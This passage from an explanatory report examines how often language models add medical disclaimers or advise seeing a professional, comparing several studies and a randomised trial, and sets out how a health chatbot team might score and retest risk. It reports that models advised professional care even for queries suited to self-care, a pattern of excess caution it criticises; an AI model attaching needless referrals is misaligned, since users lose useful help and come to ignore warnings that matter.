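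*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* seems to contradict this decline. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms persisted.

The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and excluded advice to consult a doctor. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale and recorded only the highest category in each answer. "See your doctor if the fever lasts" would count as no disclaimer in Sharma's study and as a referral in Reis's. "I am not a doctor, so please see one" would count as a disclaimer in Sharma's study but only as a referral in Reis's.

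*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. Of these answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. The 85% figure is uncertain because an AI judge produced it, and human coders often disagreed about what counted as a recommendation. In a sample of 200 answers, the humans found such advice in 74% and the judge in 85%.

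The results also varied with the model and the person asking. Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but 66% of answers to clinicians. In answers to caregivers, three successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family included a disclaimer 94%, 69% and 2% of the time. A team that relied on the first model's disclaimers and then upgraded twice would have lost nearly all of them.

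A referral may be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives users something to do, but counting either one does not show whether anyone followed the advice. In Reis and colleagues' study, a doctor and a psychologist classified about a third of the queries as suitable for self-care or a later appointment. Even so, at least nine in ten answers to those queries must have mentioned seeing a professional. Users who get that advice for every minor complaint may stop noticing it.

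The health chatbot's team should therefore track disclaimers and referrals separately. After every model update, the team can rerun a fixed set of questions from parents and clinic staff. If all 300 answers in a sample contain the notice, the chatbot probably omits it from no more than about 1% of answers.

### Testing users as well as the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, is strong evidence that thoroughly testing a model is no substitute for testing the notice in the deployed system. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, while the control group used any source they liked.

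| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The researchers attribute this to how users and models interacted. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted the problem, so the health chatbot's team can't replace its volunteers with a second AI that plays a parent.

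The trial did not test notices, and its models, including GPT-4o, are now old. A newer model may communicate better with users, but a higher test score is not enough to show that. The result also shows that the team's calculation of harmful acts is incomplete. It counts only wrong answers that users follow, but a parent may also misread a correct answer or leave out the child's weight. The planted-error test isolates the notice's effect. To find these other mistakes, the team also needs some volunteers to ask questions in their own words and decide what to do.

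### When to change the score

Assessors can lower the risk score after a trial on the chatbot's own users if even the low end of the estimated range for the notice's effect would put the risk in a lower band, and if the notice still appears reliably. If the trial is inconclusive, the score stays the same.

The score should go back up as soon as the team finds that the notice has stopped appearing, without waiting for another trial. It should also rise if the effect fades or the chatbot starts making more mistakes. Suppose a redesigned warning leaves 96 harmful acts per 10,000 consultations, just inside band 3. If a new model then raises wrong answers from 400 to 420, harmful acts rise to about 101, which is in band 4, and the score returns from 12 to 16.

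The team should retest the notice when the model or screen layout changes, when a new group of users starts using the system, or when people open sources far less often. Until then, it should treat the old result as provisional, and remove the credit if the change could plausibly push the risk over the border. Almost any change could do that to a risk at 96, but for a risk at 20 the team can keep the lower score while it retests.
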